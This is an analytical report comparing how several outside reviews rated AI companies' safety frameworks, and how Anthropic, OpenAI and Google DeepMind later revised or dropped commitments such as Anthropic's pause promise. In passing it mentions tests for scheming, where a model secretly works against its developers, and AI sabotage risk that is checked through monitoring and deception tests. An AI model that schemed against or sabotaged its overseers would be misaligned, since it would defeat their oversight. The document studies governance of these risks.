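Google DeepMind was third on frameworks and second overall, and nearly 60% of its lead over OpenAI came from the Current Harms domain. In a test of attempts to get around models' safeguards, Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro had 8 violations and OpenAI's GPT-4o had 67. The panel also considered Google DeepMind's watermarking the best in the industry. These are differences between the companies' products, and they have little to do with how either company would handle a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Without the Current Harms domain, Google DeepMind would still have been second, by 0.11 points.

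The published totals for two other companies are slightly too low. The institute gave 1.11 to Zhipu, whose six scores average 1.13, and 0.65 to Meta, whose scores average 0.67. Neither difference affects a company's letter grade or rank.

OpenAI declined to take part in the survey. xAI and Zhipu answered it, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed to material they had already published. The institute deducted "one grade step" from companies that did not engage, but only under transparency, so the penalty did not affect OpenAI's framework score. It didn't change OpenAI's overall rank either, because even if a step means a full point, adding it back would raise OpenAI to 1.49, still below Google DeepMind. OpenAI may have lost more by giving up the chance to tell the graders about any practices it had not made public.

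The institute had also planned a bonus for the smaller firms, xAI and Zhipu, because it thought industry leaders should meet a higher standard. It dropped the bonus for simplicity and stated that this did not change the ranking. Whether that is true depends on the size of the bonus. The report describes it as a third of a point, which would have lifted Zhipu from 1.11 to 1.44, ahead of OpenAI. The grading instructions describe it as a third of a grade step. If a step is the distance from a D to a D+, the bonus would be only 0.1 and the ranking would stay the same.

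### What the letters hide

The institute rounds down when it converts averages to letters. A company gets the highest letter whose value its average has reached, so Anthropic's 1.67 is a D+, although it is only 0.03 short of a C-. If one of the six graders had scored Anthropic's framework one step higher, its average would have been about 1.72 and its letter a C-. Rounding to the nearest letter would have given Anthropic a C-, OpenAI a D and Google DeepMind a D-, which is three different grades instead of the two the institute showed.

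Small gaps can look large, and larger ones can disappear, as the overall grades from several editions show.

| Comparison of overall grades | Scores | Difference | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and xAI, December 2024 | 0.65 and 0.75 | 0.10 | F and D- |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind, December 2024 | 1.32 and 1.55 | 0.23 | Both D+ |
| OpenAI, December 2025 and July 2026 | 2.31 and 2.28 | 0.03 | C+ and C |
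| Google DeepMind, December 2025 and July 2026 | 2.08 and 2.01 | 0.07 | Both C |

OpenAI's grade appeared to slip in 2026 while Google DeepMind's appeared to hold steady, although Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much. The institute gave OpenAI a C in its table for July 2026 but a C+ in the accompanying text. The C fits the rounding rule and matches the grade reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

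### Corrections and later editions

In May 2025 the Future of Life Institute corrected the first edition of its index, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). A sentence on carbon offsets had named Meta twice and now credits Anthropic and Meta. The correction did not change the framework grades, the scale, the evidence on the three frameworks, or the slightly low totals for Zhipu and Meta.

The second edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published on 17 July 2025, gave Anthropic an overall score of 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. All three had gained at least 0.2 points in seven months, and OpenAI had moved into second place.

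By the third edition, in December 2025, four indicators that match SaferAI's four dimensions had replaced the eight headings. SaferAI also supplied some of the evidence, but the institute's panel still chose the grades and weights.

| | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panellists | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Of these, on the first panel | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Framework indicators | 8 | 4 | 4 |
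| Anthropic | D+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | D- | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D- | C+ | C |
| Meta | F | D+ | C- |
| xAI | F | D+ | D |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | F | D- | D- |

Google DeepMind's framework score rose from 0.80 to at least 2.3 in a year. The company rewrote its framework between the two gradings, but three new people also joined the panel, Bengio and Kasirzadeh left, and the headings changed. No one regraded the 2024 texts with the new panel and headings, so it is unknown how much the rewrite contributed to the rise. The same applies to OpenAI, which also replaced its framework. Meta's and xAI's first gains are easier to explain, because neither company had a framework before.

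The panel may have judged some of the three frameworks graded C+ in December 2025 to be better than others, since a C+ covers scores from 2.3 up to 2.7. That edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave all three companies similar recommendations to replace loosely worded thresholds with measurable ones. Reviewers praised Meta for having the only thresholds based on outcomes, but thought its trigger for mitigation was too high. They also praised xAI for including numbers, but thought it had not explained what would happen when a model crossed a threshold.

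The panel changed again for July 2026. Newman and Dylan Hadfield-Menell left, and Robert Trager, who also works at GovAI, joined. Staff now showed the graders which parts of the European code of practice and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois applied to each domain, as background, not as a grading standard. The report's scale includes plus and minus grades, but the web page for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives values only for plain letters from A to F.

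Anthropic's framework grade rose in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), even though reviewers sharply criticised the company for dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. One wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The *AI Safety Index* praises Anthropic for detail and accountability, citing its definitions, risk tiers, named officer, third-party checks on procedure, and outside reviews of its risk reports. Because the graders chose their own weights, readers cannot tell how much the broken promise lowered Anthropic's grade, or whether some graders ignored it. A grader who considers the pause central to the first policy would find a B- hard to understand.

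Reviewers made similar complaints about the other companies. They objected that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group and that the company may adjust its requirements in response to competitors. They credited Google DeepMind with sound use of RAND's security levels, the detail missing from the 2024 sheet, but thought it had in effect abandoned its earlier language on pausing. It was also still unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment unless its executives agreed, much the same gap that staff had recorded in 2024 as "No relevant information".

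Four of the nine companies in the 2026 edition had no framework. DeepSeek and Mistral received an F, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's published frameworks had also received a D- in December 2024. The grades are therefore better suited to comparing companies within one edition than to tracking a company across editions.

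## Where the verdicts disagreed and why

The reviews that gave all three companies a total score put Anthropic first. Reviewers disagreed about which company came second and how much credit the frameworks deserved. The table shows the main comparisons, with blank cells where a reviewer gave no ranking. The last two columns show the gaps as percentages of the highest possible score, which was 5 in SaferAI's first rating and 4.3 (an A+) at the Future of Life Institute. The same percentage doesn't mean the same thing in each review, but it shows which gaps were large on the reviewer's own scale.

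| Review | Texts read | Order | First to second | Second to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, October 2023 | Statements for the Bletchley summit; only Anthropic had a framework | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | 7 | 1 |
| Federation of American Scientists, undated | RSP 1.0; Preparedness Framework (Beta) | | | |
| SaferAI's comments, probably early 2024 | RSP 1.0; Preparedness Framework (Beta) | | | |
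| METR, August 2024 | RSP 1.0; Preparedness Framework (Beta); Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 | | | |
| SaferAI's rating, October 2024 | The same three, plus model cards and research papers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind (probably), OpenAI | About 16 | 3 or less |
| Future of Life Institute, frameworks only, December 2024 | RSP of October 2024; the other two unchanged | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 18 | 2 |
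| Future of Life Institute, all domains, December 2024 | The same three, plus evidence on conduct | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | 13 | 5 |
| SaferAI's rating, July 2025 | 2025 revisions | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 2 | 13 |
| Future of Life Institute, all domains, July 2025 | 2025 revisions, plus evidence on conduct | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 13 | 8 |

Anthropic's lead in late 2024 is the firmest result in the table. It was about the same size in SaferAI's scores, which covered the September 2023 policy, and in the Future of Life Institute panel's grades, which covered the October 2024 rewrite. The similar lead doesn't show that the rewrite was an improvement. The panel liked its guidance on implementation, but a commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* called it more "subjective, qualitative, and ambiguous", because employees would design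 tests as they went along and send the evidence to a chief executive with a strong incentive to deploy. Both views fit the rewrite, which has more procedure and fewer fixed tests than the policy it replaced.

The reviewers who passed judgement also agreed that no framework was good enough. SaferAI rated no company "strong", the panel thought none of the frameworks would protect the public from unacceptable risk, and Jack Titus of the Federation of American Scientists found that none met most of the nine criteria. SaferAI and the institute published new editions in July 2025, which MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) summarised as finding that practices were generally improving but every framework was still inadequate.

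OpenAI's framework is the best one for comparing the reviewers because it stayed the same throughout 2024. If two reviews from that year disagree about it, either the reviewers judged it differently or they were counting something outside the document. Google DeepMind's framework was also unchanged from May to December. Anthropic's is the only framework for which a new version can explain a difference between the two late-2024 ratings.

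### Second place

Google DeepMind came second in three of the scored rows and OpenAI in the other three. Some of the gaps are too small to need much explanation. In October 2023 the two companies were one point apart, and neither had a framework yet. In late 2024 they were at most three points apart in SaferAI's rating and two points apart in the institute's framework grades.

These close verdicts may have depended on the scope of each review. In October 2024, SaferAI's scorers also counted model cards and research papers, and the Future of Life Institute's evidence sheets show how much Google DeepMind had published outside its framework. The company had tested its model for five kinds of dangerous ability, including scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. It had also run four persuasion experiments with 100 participants each and worked with professional forecasters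 to predict when dangerous abilities would arrive. OpenAI had tested autonomy only in part and relied on an outside group, Apollo Research, for tests of scheming.

None of this made Google DeepMind's framework more specific, so it would have helped the company with SaferAI but not with a grader who looked only at the framework. The advantage was probably modest, because OpenAI had also published studies, including one in which 44 experts with doctorates assessed its model's answers to questions about biological risks. The institute's panel also gave the two companies the same score for risk assessment.

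SaferAI stopped counting such material in July 2025, and Google DeepMind fell 13 points behind OpenAI, although both companies had revised their frameworks by then. OpenAI also moved ahead in the Future of Life Institute's broader index, because of its conduct as well as the text of its framework. The *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) credits the company with a more robust approach to risk management in its framework, with publishing its whistle-blowing policy, and with assessing models before mitigation.

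By contrast, no small change in the weights would have reversed the institute's overall ranking for December 2024. Google DeepMind scored an average of 0.30 points higher than OpenAI on the five domains other than frameworks, and 0.10 lower on frameworks. OpenAI would have come second overall only if frameworks had counted for about three quarters of the total instead of a sixth.

The order of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind has since settled. In July 2026, Axios reported that all three had kept their places in the institute's table, while Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

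### SaferAI's praise and SaferAI's score

SaferAI first praised five features of OpenAI's framework over Anthropic's, then scored Anthropic well above OpenAI in October. Those scores did not yet take Anthropic's rewrite into account, so neither text had changed, and the difference must come from what SaferAI was measuring. The three dimensions described in *Towards quantitative AI risk management* did not cover some of the strengths SaferAI had praised.

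| Strength in OpenAI's framework | Place in the October criteria |
|---|---|
| Tests after every doubling of effective compute | Under procedures for noticing when a model crosses a threshold |
| Safety drills, a dedicated team and a set structure for decisions | None, because SaferAI left out internal governance |
| A board that can reverse the chief executive's decisions | None, for the same reason |
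| A search for risks outside the four categories | Under risk identification |
| Forecasts of how risks grow with larger models | No heading of its own, though it could support other items |

SaferAI's ratings better reflected the three points on which it had preferred Anthropic's policy. SaferAI scored mitigation objectives, which include describing the attackers that security must stop, and evaluation procedures, which include regular tests for improvements after training. It had no separate heading for publishing test results, but the scorers could count published results as evidence.

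A policy could also earn very little for a strength that fit the criteria. In its comments, SaferAI welcomed OpenAI's promise to "continually run a process" for finding unknown categories of risk. But in SaferAI's marks as of July 2025, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), 70% of the credit for an internal search depends on its method, including the time, resources and model access the searchers get. OpenAI's revised framework scored 3% on unknown risks, and the other four companies listed there scored 0%.

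The two documents also had different purposes. SaferAI sent its comments to OpenAI as feedback, and they praised the framework as better than Anthropic's, the only other one available. The October rating measured every company against practices from other industries. SaferAI had never approved of OpenAI's framework as a whole, and the same comments called some thresholds much too high.

### "Net-positive" and a D-

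Titus called safety frameworks net-positive and deserving of encouragement, while the institute's panel gave OpenAI's framework a D-. Both read the same OpenAI text, but Titus compared the frameworks with having no policy, and the panel graded them on how likely they were to keep risks acceptable. A C meant that a framework probably would, and a D meant that it might.

Titus's detailed findings would have led to a similar grade on that scale. Titus thought neither company's mitigations were cautious enough, which rules out "probably", but thought some of the commitments were costly enough to be sincere, which suggests a grade above F. The panel considered the frameworks effective to some degree, so the two verdicts don't contradict each other.

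Events outside the text may have lowered the panel's grade. Panellists could use their own knowledge, and when grading governance they criticised OpenAI for disbanding safety teams and moving towards a for-profit structure. Nobody outside the panel can tell whether these events also affected the framework grade.

### Two readers on the Effective Altruism Forum

The ratings can be checked against two Effective Altruism Forum posts by people who weren't producing a rating. In *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Akash Wasil assessed the document while it was still new and, like SaferAI, preferred it to Anthropic's in several respects. Wasil thought there was about an 80% chance that policymakers and other non-experts would find OpenAI's text much clearer, and proposed testing this by having policymakers spend an hour with each document and then summarise its concrete points. Wasil often found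 Anthropic's style corporate and felt it signalled to policymakers that the situation was under control.

Wasil also liked OpenAI's sample tests, four risk levels and emergency plans, but wanted drills five to twelve times a year instead of once. Wasil and SaferAI both preferred Anthropic's approach to securing model weights because it specified which attackers should be unable to steal a model.

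Wasil praised OpenAI's framework for its concreteness, while the institute's panel found it too short on detail, because they were interested in different details. OpenAI was fairly concrete about the ratings at which it would stop deployment or development, but much less so about the safeguards that would bring a rating back down. Wasil saw this gap too, and thought much of the framework's value depended on how demanding those safeguards were. The text allowed OpenAI to choose a loose safeguard, such as fine-tuning a model until doctoral students could no longer trick it into designing biological weapons, or a strict one, such as stopping work until researchers understood much better how such models function.

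Wasil also chose to be constructive, deliberately not dwelling on complaints such as "more is needed" and concentrating on what the company could realistically change. A reader who treated the post's tone as a rating would therefore overrate the framework.

*I read every major AI lab's safety plan*, from late 2024, is a closer check on the panel because it covers the same three versions. It describes Anthropic's policy as the most concretely defined because it commits the company from the outset to halt if it can't confidently mitigate extreme risks. It describes Google DeepMind's as the vaguest on how to bring out a model's full abilities, and as giving little detail on the extra safeguards the company would apply before resuming development. These judgments fit the panel's framework grades, which put Anthropic ahead and Google DeepMind slightly behind OpenAI.

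On security, though, the post shows why a careful reader might have put Google DeepMind second. Google DeepMind set out measures at five levels, while OpenAI only outlined the types of measure it might take. The post also credits OpenAI for admitting on the first page of its framework that the science of catastrophic AI risk has fallen far short of what is needed. None of the main reviews had a criterion for such candour.

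The post's overall judgement is that all three companies had written plans to make plans. A real plan, it argues, would name the tests and when the company would run them, specify the score that triggers each safeguard, and give evidence that the test detects the danger and the safeguard prevents it. The post also points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%, while the company's policy promised to keep risks below "acceptable levels". It objects that the frameworks resemble routine safety documents from other industries and don't warn readers that failure is a real possibility even if the companies carry them out perfectly. It doesn't claim that Amodei finds a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe acceptable.

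Two blog posts suggest that SaferAI was not the only reviewer to give OpenAI's text a mixed reception early in 2024. They are too little evidence for ranking the frameworks, and one of them covers only a single framework.

### Credit for vague wording

METR said that all three companies meant to bring out their models' full abilities. For Google DeepMind, it relied on one sentence from a list of future work. *I read every major AI lab's safety plan* quoted the same sentence as evidence that Google DeepMind was the vaguest of the three. The verdicts differed because METR was checking whether the policies mentioned the topic, while the post's writer was looking for a commitment.

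Different scoring rules can produce large gaps between reviews' scores. A company that gave vague answers on every subject could score 50% under Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues' rules, but only about 10% on SaferAI's 2025 scale. This partly explains why the three companies scored between 74% and 82% in 2023 but between 20% and 35% in 2025. SaferAI also used a more demanding list of criteria and scored frameworks instead of general statements.

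Clear wording could count against a company, too. Titus criticised Anthropic for its emergency exception. *I read every major AI lab's safety plan* agrees that the exception shows a way that safety frameworks undermine themselves when companies are racing, but says the other two companies would probably do the same and that Anthropic arguably deserves credit for admitting it. Deducting points only for disclosed exceptions gives companies a reason not to disclose them.

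### Numbers, governance and first place

Anthropic's first place was less secure in 2025 than the rankings suggest. Anthropic came last of five companies, behind Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, in the marks published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which give heavy weight to stated risk tolerances. The other companies' policies contained more of the numbers and explicit limits that SaferAI wanted.

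In the revised scores that Stelling and colleagues give for twelve companies, Anthropic leads OpenAI by about one point overall because of governance, where it scores 49% to OpenAI's 35%. On the other three dimensions, OpenAI averages 33% and Anthropic 29%. SaferAI gave governance a weight of 25%, and the two companies would tie if the weight were about 19%. Both weights are reasonable, so these scores don't show that either company had the better framework.

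Anthropic did better on governance partly because it had features that most companies lacked. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic documented a role similar to an executive risk officer, and that seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

SaferAI did not score governance in 2024, but this may not have favoured Anthropic over OpenAI. OpenAI received no credit for its drills and its board, and Anthropic received none for its governance provisions. SaferAI would have had to score both original texts on governance to show which company lost more.

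The companies' ranking also changes with the topic being rated. In Zach Stein-Perlman's planning category, which covers preparation for dangerous capabilities arriving soon, Google DeepMind scored higher than Anthropic, and OpenAI scored zero.

### One clause in nine reviews

OpenAI's beta framework left decisions to the company's leadership but let the board reverse them. The clause is short and clear, and it did not change during 2024, so it shows how much the assessment of a feature depends on the reviewer.

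| Reviewer | What happened to the clause |
|---|---|
| Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | Could not count, because OpenAI published its framework seven weeks later |
| SaferAI, in its comments | Earned credit as one of five improvements on Anthropic's policy |
| Federation of American Scientists | Probably earned some credit, within a decision-making structure that Titus found commendable |
| Wasil | Noted, but not considered enough |
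| METR | Could earn nothing, because METR gave no verdicts |
| Alaga and colleagues at GovAI | Would fit under oversight, but they graded no company |
| SaferAI, in its October rating | Could not count, because SaferAI left out internal governance |
| Future of Life Institute | Listed by staff without judgement; the panel's published comments on frameworks don't mention it |
| *I read every major AI lab's safety plan* | Left out, along with the rest of governance |

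SaferAI thought the OpenAI board's power to reverse leadership's decisions added substantial protection. Wasil was less impressed, because leadership held essentially all the other power. If the chief executive thought a model was safe and the chair of the Safety Advisory Group thought it might well cause a catastrophe, the chief executive's view would prevail unless the board stepped in. Wasil wanted the chair and the head of the Preparedness team to have vetoes. A veto stops a decision before the company acts on it, without relying on the board to learn of the decision, disagree with it, and reverse it in time.

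Wasil also hedged on whether the board could remove the chief executive, correcting "can" to "might be able to". OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, a month before the company published the framework, and Altman returned within days. A reviewer judging only the text can ignore that episode, but one judging whether the clause would work has to decide how much it matters. A reviewer judging conduct would want an example of the board reversing a safety decision.

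The institute's method could have counted the board twice, because its panel saw the clause under frameworks and the board of directors was a separate indicator under governance. Under governance, the panel commended OpenAI's original non-profit structure. SaferAI had left governance out to avoid double counting. Neither organisation published a score for the clause.

### How independent the reviews are

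Several of the reviews drew on the same few sources. METR's 2023 blog post influenced the frameworks, and Titus used it as a source of criteria. The Future of Life Institute based its framework headings on publications by METR and GovAI, and named SaferAI's ratings and Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch as two of the most comprehensive related projects. It also used SaferAI's ratings as evidence in its sheet on risk assessment, which states that no information was available for xAI and apparently links to Chow's article about the ratings as the source.

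Some of the people also overlap. Stein-Perlman co-wrote the 2023 rapid review before starting AI Lab Watch. Jonas Schuett commented on that review, then co-wrote GovAI's rubric. Many of SaferAI's 65 criteria include practices that experts broadly supported in a survey Schuett had led. Yoshua Bengio endorsed SaferAI's ratings in October 2024 and sat on the institute's panel that December. Such overlap is normal in a small field and doesn't suggest that anyone copied a grade.

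Agreement between reviewers is stronger evidence when they work independently. Suppose two reviewers each have a 70% chance of correctly picking the better of two frameworks. If they work independently and agree, the chance that they are right is 84% (0.49 divided by 0.58). If the second reviewer always copies the first one's verdict, the chance stays at 70%. If the second copies that verdict half the time and otherwise judges independently, it is about 75% when they agree.

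SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute published ratings on the same day in July 2025. Both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and TIME presented them as two new studies. But the institute's index used SaferAI's detailed marks as indicators, so their agreement on frameworks is not fully independent.

The institute's panel had evidence from SaferAI but reached some different conclusions. In its first set of scores for twelve companies, SaferAI placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, with 22% against 20%. In December 2025, the panel gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+. It also gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, although SaferAI scored both at least 13 points above Google DeepMind.

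The reviewers also drew their criteria from different sources. METR and Titus worked largely from existing policies, which may favour Anthropic because its policy came first and others built on it. SaferAI started from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and still ranked Anthropic first in 2024. Despite these different starting points, Titus and SaferAI both complained that companies didn't state how much risk they would accept, which is a stronger form of agreement than using the same headings.

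Reviews that share criteria can miss the same problems. The main reviews sort risks by type, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, as the companies do. Wasil objected that if a model can design a new biological weapon, its general scientific reasoning is probably dangerous too, even if the developer removes that one ability. Wasil suggested that OpenAI keep its categories but add general safety levels like Anthropic's. A reviewer who checks each category separately could give full marks to a company that had removed the specific ability but left the general reasoning intact.

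## Whether the reviews changed or predicted company conduct

Supporters of public ratings claim that the ratings push companies to improve and help the public decide whose commitments to trust. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all rewritten their frameworks since the first reviews, so there is now some evidence on both claims.

### Requests and revisions

The best evidence of influence would be a company naming a review as its reason for a change. Anthropic explains its revisions at length but names no review in its accounts of the October 2024 and February 2026 rewrites. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) ends with thanks to "the many external groups" that gave feedback. It does not list the groups, which may have included some of the reviewers.

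The two ratings of companies are unlikely to have shaped Anthropic's October 2024 policy. SaferAI published its scores 13 days before the policy took effect, and the Future of Life Institute published its index eight weeks after. But several written reviews had come out early enough for Anthropic to act on them.

| Earlier request or complaint | Reviewer | Anthropic's October 2024 policy | Direction |
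|---|---|---|---|
| Define thresholds more clearly, by type of risk | Anderson-Samways and colleagues; Titus | Separate thresholds for weapons and AI research | Towards |
| Tell governments when a model crosses a threshold | Anderson-Samways and colleagues | Would tell the US government if a model needed ASL-3 protections | Towards |
| Prepare more fully for a pause | Anderson-Samways and colleagues | Exercises for staff, but no arrangements with customers or rivals | Partly towards |
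| Let outsiders check results at ASL-3 | Anderson-Samways and colleagues | Outside review of procedures, and independent checks of security | Partly towards |
| State how much risk is acceptable | Titus; SaferAI | Still "acceptable levels" | No change |
| Make theft by any attacker unlikely at ASL-3 | Titus | Excludes state programmes that target the company | Away |
| Emergency exception weakens the policy | Titus | A broader exception | Away |
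| Test regularly for improvements after training | SaferAI, which held up Anthropic's three-month rule as a model | Six months instead of three | Away |

The table covers only some of the reviewers' requests, so it can't show how often Anthropic did what they asked, but it does show that the company was willing to go against them. Anthropic attributed the longer testing interval to its own experience. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, so it concluded that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. It also dropped its sixfold safety margin because it had found that its methods couldn't predict the margin with confidence.

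SaferAI sent its ten suggestions directly to OpenAI, and OpenAI's April 2025 framework matches a few of them. SaferAI had asked the company to publish results and to explain what makes a test a good guide to risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI promised to publish the factors behind its decisions on major deployments, and described investing in tests with "high precision and high recall", meaning few false alarms and few missed dangers. But OpenAI also gave up testing at every doubling of effective compute, which SaferAI had praised, and stopped tracking persuasion, which Titus had counted in OpenAI's favour.

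Google DeepMind's revisions show why a change that matches a reviewer's criticism is weak evidence that the review caused it. Reviewers complained in 2024 that the company had not decided which protections went with which capability level, and its next version filled much of that gap. But Google DeepMind had announced in May 2024, before most of the reviews, that it would do this work. The next version also named three internal councils, filling a gap that the Future of Life Institute's staff had recorded, but version 3.0 removed the names, so any effect of the institute's criticism lasted for only one version.

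Ratings might have more effect on companies with no framework. In late 2024, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu all received the lowest label or grade from at least one of the two raters. All four had promised in Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025. Meta and xAI did so, but Stelling and colleagues list Mistral and Zhipu among six signatories that had not. A bad rating and a public deadline therefore did not make every company publish. For Meta and xAI, nobody can separate the effect of the rating from that of the deadline.

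G42's policy is the clearest case of a reviewer shaping a framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI contributed to writing the policy, which they later ranked third among twelve. METR had helped Anthropic in much the same way. Helping to draft a policy is probably a more reliable way to change it than publishing a score, but it leaves the reviewer grading its own advice.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

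Anthropic came first in every review that scored all three companies, and *I read every major AI lab's safety plan* singled out Anthropic's promise to halt. The company's February 2026 rewrite of its policy is therefore a good test of whether a high rating predicts that a promise will last.

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic lists four dangers: known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types that could cause far more damage than COVID-19, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. For each, it separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps its ASL-3 protections as a minimum for both kinds of weapons. For the new types, it recommends that developers also have security at roughly RAND's level 4, which is meant to stop theft by states, but it does not promise to reach that level on its own.

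The recommendations now say that a developer should make a "strong argument" that its model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This replaces fixed safety levels with lists of controls, which Anthropic had come to consider "overly rigid". For sabotage, the developer might argue that the model lacks the necessary skills, that the company monitors it closely, or that tests show no tendency to deceive. This approach lets a developer use better methods as they appear, but it also makes a breach harder to identify, because people can disagree about whether an argument is strong.

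Some of Anthropic's commitments now depend on its competitors. The main ones concern a "highly capable" model, which could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace from 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
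| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety | At least match their protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that costs no more to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind and has weaker safeguards | No specific commitment |

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the last situation is missing from Anthropic's table and is the most likely one. By July 2026, Anthropic had added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover, but this statement of intent sets no condition that would require a pause.

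Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which situation applies. Comparative reviews could help, but only if they examined safeguards in use as well as published frameworks.

Anthropic also introduced Risk Reports, which it promised to publish every three to six months. In each one, it must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If its case for proceeding relies heavily on the risk that competitors already create, its board and the trust that advises it must both approve. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets nonbinding public goals. SaferAI had long wanted companies to discuss risk itself instead of capabilities alone, and the reports move in that direction. But Anthropic still doesn't have to state in advance the level of risk at which it would stop.

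### Anthropic's reasons

The new policy's central argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported.

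Anthropic adds that its thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory study to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time the study ended. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but such ambiguous evidence was unlikely to persuade them.

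Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the later requirements alone. RAND describes its highest security level, intended to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the model weights from state-backed thieves by then without a pause that might last years, or an equally large sacrifice.

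This gave the people assessing a model a bad incentive to conclude that it had not crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could halt the business. Williams and Freund, two GovAI researchers, find this part of the case persuasive in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They think it is better to admit that a promise is unrealistic than to keep it on paper and argue around it when it applies.

### The charge of a broken promise

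According to thezvi, Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Thezvi also objects that the new policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic both makes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough. "If all you have to do is make a self-convincing safety case," thezvi argues, a company can always make one when enough is at stake.

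Karnofsky answers that the policy was always open to revision and had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that the policy was a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

The earlier texts partly support each side. The 2023 exception was limited to extreme emergencies. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic widened it in October 2024 to cover cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Yet when Anthropic announced that version, it repeated its "core commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards and did not mention the wider exception. People who relied on the 2023 text therefore have good grounds for complaint. Those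 who read the whole 2024 policy had some warning, unlike those who read only the announcement.

Anthropic changed the policy before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind, so nobody knows whether it would have kept its promise to pause. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, but they regret losing the commitment because a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger. They expect a report that admits high risk while justifying a release to attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

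Criticism after the rewrite may have had more effect than the 2024 ratings. Anthropic revised two passages in April 2026 because "readers noted" that they were unclear. One revision specified that the research threshold refers to the pace of AI progress as a whole, not to researchers' productivity. The other made explicit that the company remained free to pause. Later that month, Anthropic let its trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Williams and Freund had complained in March that the policy required such reviews only under narrow conditions. The timing is consistent with their having influenced the change, but Anthropic did not name them or any other critic.

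### Which promises lasted

Anthropic changed other promises besides the pause as they came due, and several of these can be traced through its changelog and its online record of updates.

| Promise | When it mattered | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Test every three months | It finished a round late in 2024 | Doubled the interval in October 2024 |
| Define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | It first applied ASL-3 protections in May 2025 | Dropped the promise in March 2025 |
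| Guard ASL-3 models against misuse | May 2025 | Put the safeguards in place |
| Protect ASL-3 models against most insiders | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders that month |
| Make a written case about misaligned goals once a model could replace a junior researcher | By early February 2026, it was finding this ability hard to rule out | Removed that threshold two weeks later |
| Keep state-backed thieves out at higher thresholds | Possibly within two years | Made this an industry recommendation in February 2026 |

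Anthropic gave reasons for these changes, including that insiders mattered little to its main weapons scenario, in which many people bypass the safeguards of a model they can already use. It had also published a report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, even though it judged that the model had not crossed the research threshold. Still, of these six promises, only the misuse safeguards remained in roughly their original form.

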